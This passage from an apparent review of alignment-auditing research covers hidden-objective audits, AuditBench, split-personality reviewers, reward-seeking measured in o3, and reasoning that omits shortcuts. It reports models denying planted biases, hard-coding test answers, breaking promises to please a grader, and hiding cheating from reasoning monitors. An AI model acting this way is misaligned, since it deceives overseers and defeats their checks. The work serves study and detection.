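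Three of the teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send messages to the model and did not find it. One team's failure is weak evidence about what auditors can learn from conversation alone.

The first three teams had training data that included documents describing the biases outright, an advantage that auditors may not have in practice. If a model picked up an objective by accident, as the CoinRun agents did, no document would describe it.

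Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI investigator, which solved it 13% of the time when working alone (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). Investigators tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools were interpretability and a search of the training data. Anthropic had used this task while developing the investigator, so these rates may be too high.

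Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tried two indirect ways of eliciting information about their model's biases. In one, the model writes the user's next message. In the other, it continues a text about "the assistant" in the third person. Marks and colleagues had found information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of these samples, respectively. In the replication, both rates were close to zero after the model was trained not to disclose its biases.

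Examining the replicated model's internal features was more promising. One feature was active when the model inserted an unnecessary population figure, recommended a movie or urged the user to vote, and also when it read the documents that described these biases. This suggests that these different habits have something in common. But the feature was also active on chemistry and other technical text, and Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

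### A second voice in the same model

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, tried to get the replicated model to report on itself. They trained extra weights that stay off while the model answers a user, so the weights can't affect the answer. Once the answer is complete, they switch the weights on and ask for a review, which ends in a verdict of pass or fail.

| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
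|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the extra weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

A version whose extra weights were trained without examples of reward hacking or related problems did about as well, which suggests that the honesty carried over from other topics. Some reviews identified the exact bias. According to one, the model had added a population figure because its reward model favored such figures.

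The model may be recognizing a pattern rather than reporting its own motive. It had read the documents about the biases, and the ordinary Llama model had not. Someone who knows the list of biases can spot an out-of-place population figure in anybody's writing. A fairer comparison would be a model that had read the same documents but had not been trained to exploit the biases. The review request also specified what kind of problem to look for, so the test is easier than finding an unknown objective.

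### Fifty-six models to audit

A single planted objective can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 behaviors into versions of Llama 3.3. They taught each behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess matched the planted behavior.

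| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat plus many samples of the model writing as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat plus many forced openings to the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat plus summaries of the 50 Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat plus steering the model's activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

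The three best tools use a helper model to write varied prompts in bulk. When the investigator wrote its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. Honesty steering hurt the investigation because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false leads.

Success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behavior. Having the model continue raw text revealed 86.6% of the behaviors in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents. In the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more effectively not to confess, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Learning a behavior through reinforcement learning is probably more like learning it from examples than from a description, although neither is a close match.

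Investigators also failed to use some helpful evidence. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. With another model, which was skeptical of AI regulation, the same tool raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. With forced openings, which don't require access to the network's internals, 15 runs succeeded.

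Most of these 14 behaviors are closer to habits than to objectives. One model grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and another flatters its users. A model that secretly tries to make users emotionally attached comes closer to having a goal. In either case, the investigator succeeds by naming the behavior, even without knowing what outcome the model would pursue in other situations.

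A model that doesn't try to hide is easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Audits of this kind search for an objective that somebody planted. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead looked for one that may have developed during ordinary training. They wanted to know whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it believes its grader rewards. The two usually coincide, as the coin and the end of the level did.

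Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about what different parties prefer. The documents never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

Changing only a model's belief about the grader is not enough to show whether it seeks reward. Suppose the model learns that the grader prefers explicit loops to list comprehensions, two ways of writing the same step in Python code. If it starts writing loops, it may be seeking reward, or it may have concluded that users like loops too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law favored comprehensions, the model inferred that the leadership must agree and switched to comprehensions.

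The documents therefore have to set the parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and another copy learns the reverse. Three imaginary models show how the comparison works:

| What the model follows | Comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't | Comprehensions when users want them and the grader doesn't | Gap |
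|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 95% | 5% | +90 points |
| Users | 5% | 95% | −90 points |
| Its own habit | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Neither document set is informative alone, because a model might write comprehensions anyway. Reversing the documents controls for that habit. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, since it can also mean that the model did not learn what the documents said.

Percentages have little room to move near 0% or 100%, so for coding style the researchers report the gap in log-odds:

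$\Delta = \ln\dfrac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\dfrac{p_2}{1-p_2}$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates in the two copies.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this to weak training, because the original model already leaned that way. The method also worked on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. That model's average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

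They then applied the method to four stages of a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. At each stage they made 36 altered copies, covering three coding styles and both directions of every pairing among the grader, users, leadership and EU law. They included EU law as a party with little relevance to a coding model. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favor of the grader grew during training, whichever party it was paired with. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, though they should have grown too if later versions had simply learned the documents better.

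In a further test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
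|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late version looks honest or dishonest depending on what it has learned about its grader. An ordinary honesty test would have shown only one of these behaviors. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

Like a trained game-playing policy, a trained language model no longer receives any reward, but it can act on a belief about what is rewarded. An experimenter can change that belief, which comes close to the devaluation experiments with rats.

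The result is good evidence that the grader's preferences guide many of the late model's choices on these tasks, but it doesn't show why. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may value approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other goal, and their measure doesn't distinguish between these. A party they did not test might have even more influence. The evidence on how training changes the model comes from one run and mostly from short programming tasks. The altered copies may also differ from the original in unintended ways.

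Models also often treat scenarios as possible tests. When the researchers put the conflict directly in a prompt, one OpenAI model treated it as a test and responded in the users' favor. This is one reason the researchers trained the beliefs into the models instead.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

In some of these runs, the late o3 model wrote down what it was doing. In one example, it recalled that leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, considered how a grader would score the result, and decided to make the promise and then break it. This is a very clear statement of a motive, although the researchers picked out the example.

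A language model's written reasoning is a more plausible explanation of its choice than a critic's value estimates are, because the reasoning is part of the input from which the model generates its answer. Changing the reasoning can therefore change the answer. But the reasoning may omit some of what affected the answer. Dietz and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time.

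Training can make such omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, the model sometimes took shortcuts, which earned reward without doing the task as intended. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

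Over the same run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run that kept the reasoning hidden from the training process, the frequency of these words stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline.

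If a model repeatedly writes in its reasoning that it will satisfy the grader and then does so, an auditor has good reason to take this seriously as evidence of its goal. Reasoning that never mentions the grader is much weaker evidence that the model lacks this goal, especially when training has put pressure on the reasoning.

### Asking the model

The most direct approach is to train a model to answer questions honestly and then ask what goal it is pursuing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* examines whether training can guarantee honest answers. Its argument is about questions on the state of the world, but it applies naturally to questions about a model's goal.

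The paper defines an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable. The developers reward answers using only what they can observe. The paper assumes that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the model is ideally capable, meaning it finds the best policy for its utility under any change in the environment.

The paper's main theorem assumes that the evaluator who grades the answers makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. An honest model then earns full reward, and so does an evaluation simulator, a model that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. Their answers differ only where the evaluator is wrong. If the training method does not favor one model over another when both perform equally well in training, it may produce either.

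A second theorem covers evaluators who already make mistakes during training. If the model can learn the pattern of those mistakes, every ideally capable model becomes an evaluation simulator, because honesty now earns less reward.

Suppose developers plant a known goal in each of a hundred models, ask each model about its goal, and reward correct answers. Their grading is perfect because they planted the goals. They then question a model that has picked up an unplanned goal nobody suspects. An honest model would name the goal, but an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the developers believe is correct, would deny having it. Both would have done equally well on the hundred planted goals.

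The replicated model of Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues is an extreme example of the second theorem. Training it not to confess consistently rewarded false denials, and the model learned to make them.

The paper's title is stronger than its result. The main theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator, and it covers only methods that don't distinguish between models with equally good behavior. It doesn't cover a method that favors honest models because of their internal workings. Real training also tends to favor some models over others, and honesty might be easier to learn than a detailed model of the evaluator.

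Experiments can show which of the two a method tends to produce, but only if the questions cover things the evaluator doesn't know. The study by Dietz and colleagues nearly meets this condition. The extra weights were trained without any mention of the invented biases, so a model that only predicted what an uninformed reviewer would say should have missed many of them. The actual model flagged nearly all the biased answers, which is encouraging, but it had been told to look for this type of problem, which revealed part of the answer.
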